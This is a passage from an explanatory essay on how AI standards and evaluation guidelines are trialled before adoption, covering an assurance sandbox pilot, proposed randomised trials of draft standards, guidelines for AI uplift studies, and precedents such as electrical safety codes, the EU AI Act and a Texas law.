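The authority used what it had learned to write a draft "starter kit" for testing applications, which it opened for comment the same month. The draft covered hallucinations, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through hostile prompts. In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covered agents.

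The pilot lasted only about three months, much less than a single ISO drafting cycle, and it identified missing test data as a practical obstacle that better wording could not remove. But the participants were volunteers, and the testing companies had an interest in showing that testing was useful. Each product generally had one tester, so the pilot could not show whether two testers would agree. It also did not measure whether the tests made the products less harmful.

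### Experimental standardisation

Prifti and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of trial, which they call experimental standardisation. A standards body would test a draft's effects and effectiveness before adopting it. The idea comes from experimental legislation, in which a government tries out a rule for a limited time or in a limited area and then decides whether to keep it.

The committees writing harmonised AI standards to support EU law lack knowledge about what works, and critics question their right to decide matters that affect the public. Prifti and colleagues argue that experiments would help with both problems, because scientists and policymakers would design them together and the results would give people a better reason to accept the standard. Lane's proposal for NIST would also test whether standards work, but mainly by measuring what happens after adoption.

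No trial under this name is known, so the benefits are still theoretical. In a hypothetical trial of the draft European standard on bias, the organisers would recruit providers of hiring tools and randomly choose half of them to follow the draft for six months. An independent laboratory would then test every tool without knowing which group it came from. The organisers would compare the groups' results and costs, and ask the providers which clauses they found unclear.

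Finding enough providers is difficult. Suppose 20% of tools fail the laboratory's test without the standard and 10% fail with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the organisers would need about 200 tools in each group. Few AI markets have 400 providers willing to take part. A smaller trial could still reveal unclear clauses and unexpected costs, which may be the most useful result at that stage.

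Even a good trial would measure the draft's effect on volunteers who know researchers are watching them, and companies might behave differently once a certificate is worth money. A trial's results could also be out of date by the time it ends, so it suits requirements that will probably outlast the current generation of models.

### Guidelines that their authors call provisional

The methods for such experiments are also still developing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials, often called uplift studies, in which researchers give AI to some people and not others, then compare how well they do.

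The field needs at least a shared vocabulary. RAND, an American research institute, uses "uplift" for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. A policymaker comparing their uplift results could therefore be comparing three different things.

Many of the guidelines deal with problems that older kinds of trial don't have. For example, members of the group without AI may secretly use a chatbot, or the developer may update the model halfway through. Researchers should therefore monitor who uses AI and keep the same model version throughout. The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. In the hiring trial above, this would raise the number of tools needed in each group from about 200 to about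 340.

The authors call their work a starting point, not a finished standard. They acknowledge that nobody has piloted the guidelines as a whole or shown that following them improves research. Some of the individual practices have better support. For instance, studies have found that journals requiring data sharing publish more reproducible results.

The paper recommends the guidelines as a checklist for planning studies and a rubric for judging them, but its limitations section says that experts should review and test parts of the framework before anyone uses it for those purposes. A journal could easily adopt the 33 points and overlook that warning. The authors also reject partial adoption because the guidelines depend on one another, so a small research team can't start with just the ones that take the fewest resources.

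NIST published a draft on the same subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### When provisional texts become requirements

The trial guidelines express the hope that institutions will eventually make some of them compulsory, such as registering a study's plan in advance. The model for this is the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines for scientific journals, which a committee proposed in 2015 and thousands of journals and organisations adopted. In 2025, after ten years of use, an advisory board published a substantially revised version following public comment.

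Standards for electrical safety developed faster. In 1995 Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation founded by insurers, investigated devices that cut the power when faulty wiring sparks. It published a voluntary standard for them in late 1996. The US National Electrical Code included a requirement for the devices in 1999, after they had been built and tested. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although newer wiring and other changes may explain part of the fall.

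The European AI Act also grew out of a provisional text. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines with a draft list of questions for companies to ask about their AI systems. More than 350 organisations took part in a pilot, and the group published a revised list in July 2020. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from those guidelines and cited the pilot as evidence that they were practical. In the pilot, organisations tried out questions such as whether they had considered the system's accuracy, but they did not try to prove to an authority that the accuracy was "appropriate". The pilot therefore gave little warning of the problem that later delayed the law.

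A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 refers to NIST's profile for generative AI, which the agency wrote as voluntary guidance. A company that finds a violation through an internal review can use substantial compliance with the profile, or with another recognised framework, as part of its defence. The law refers to the profile's most recent version, so companies will not have to follow an outdated text if NIST revises it. The drawback is that NIST can change the conditions of a legal defence by revising the profile.
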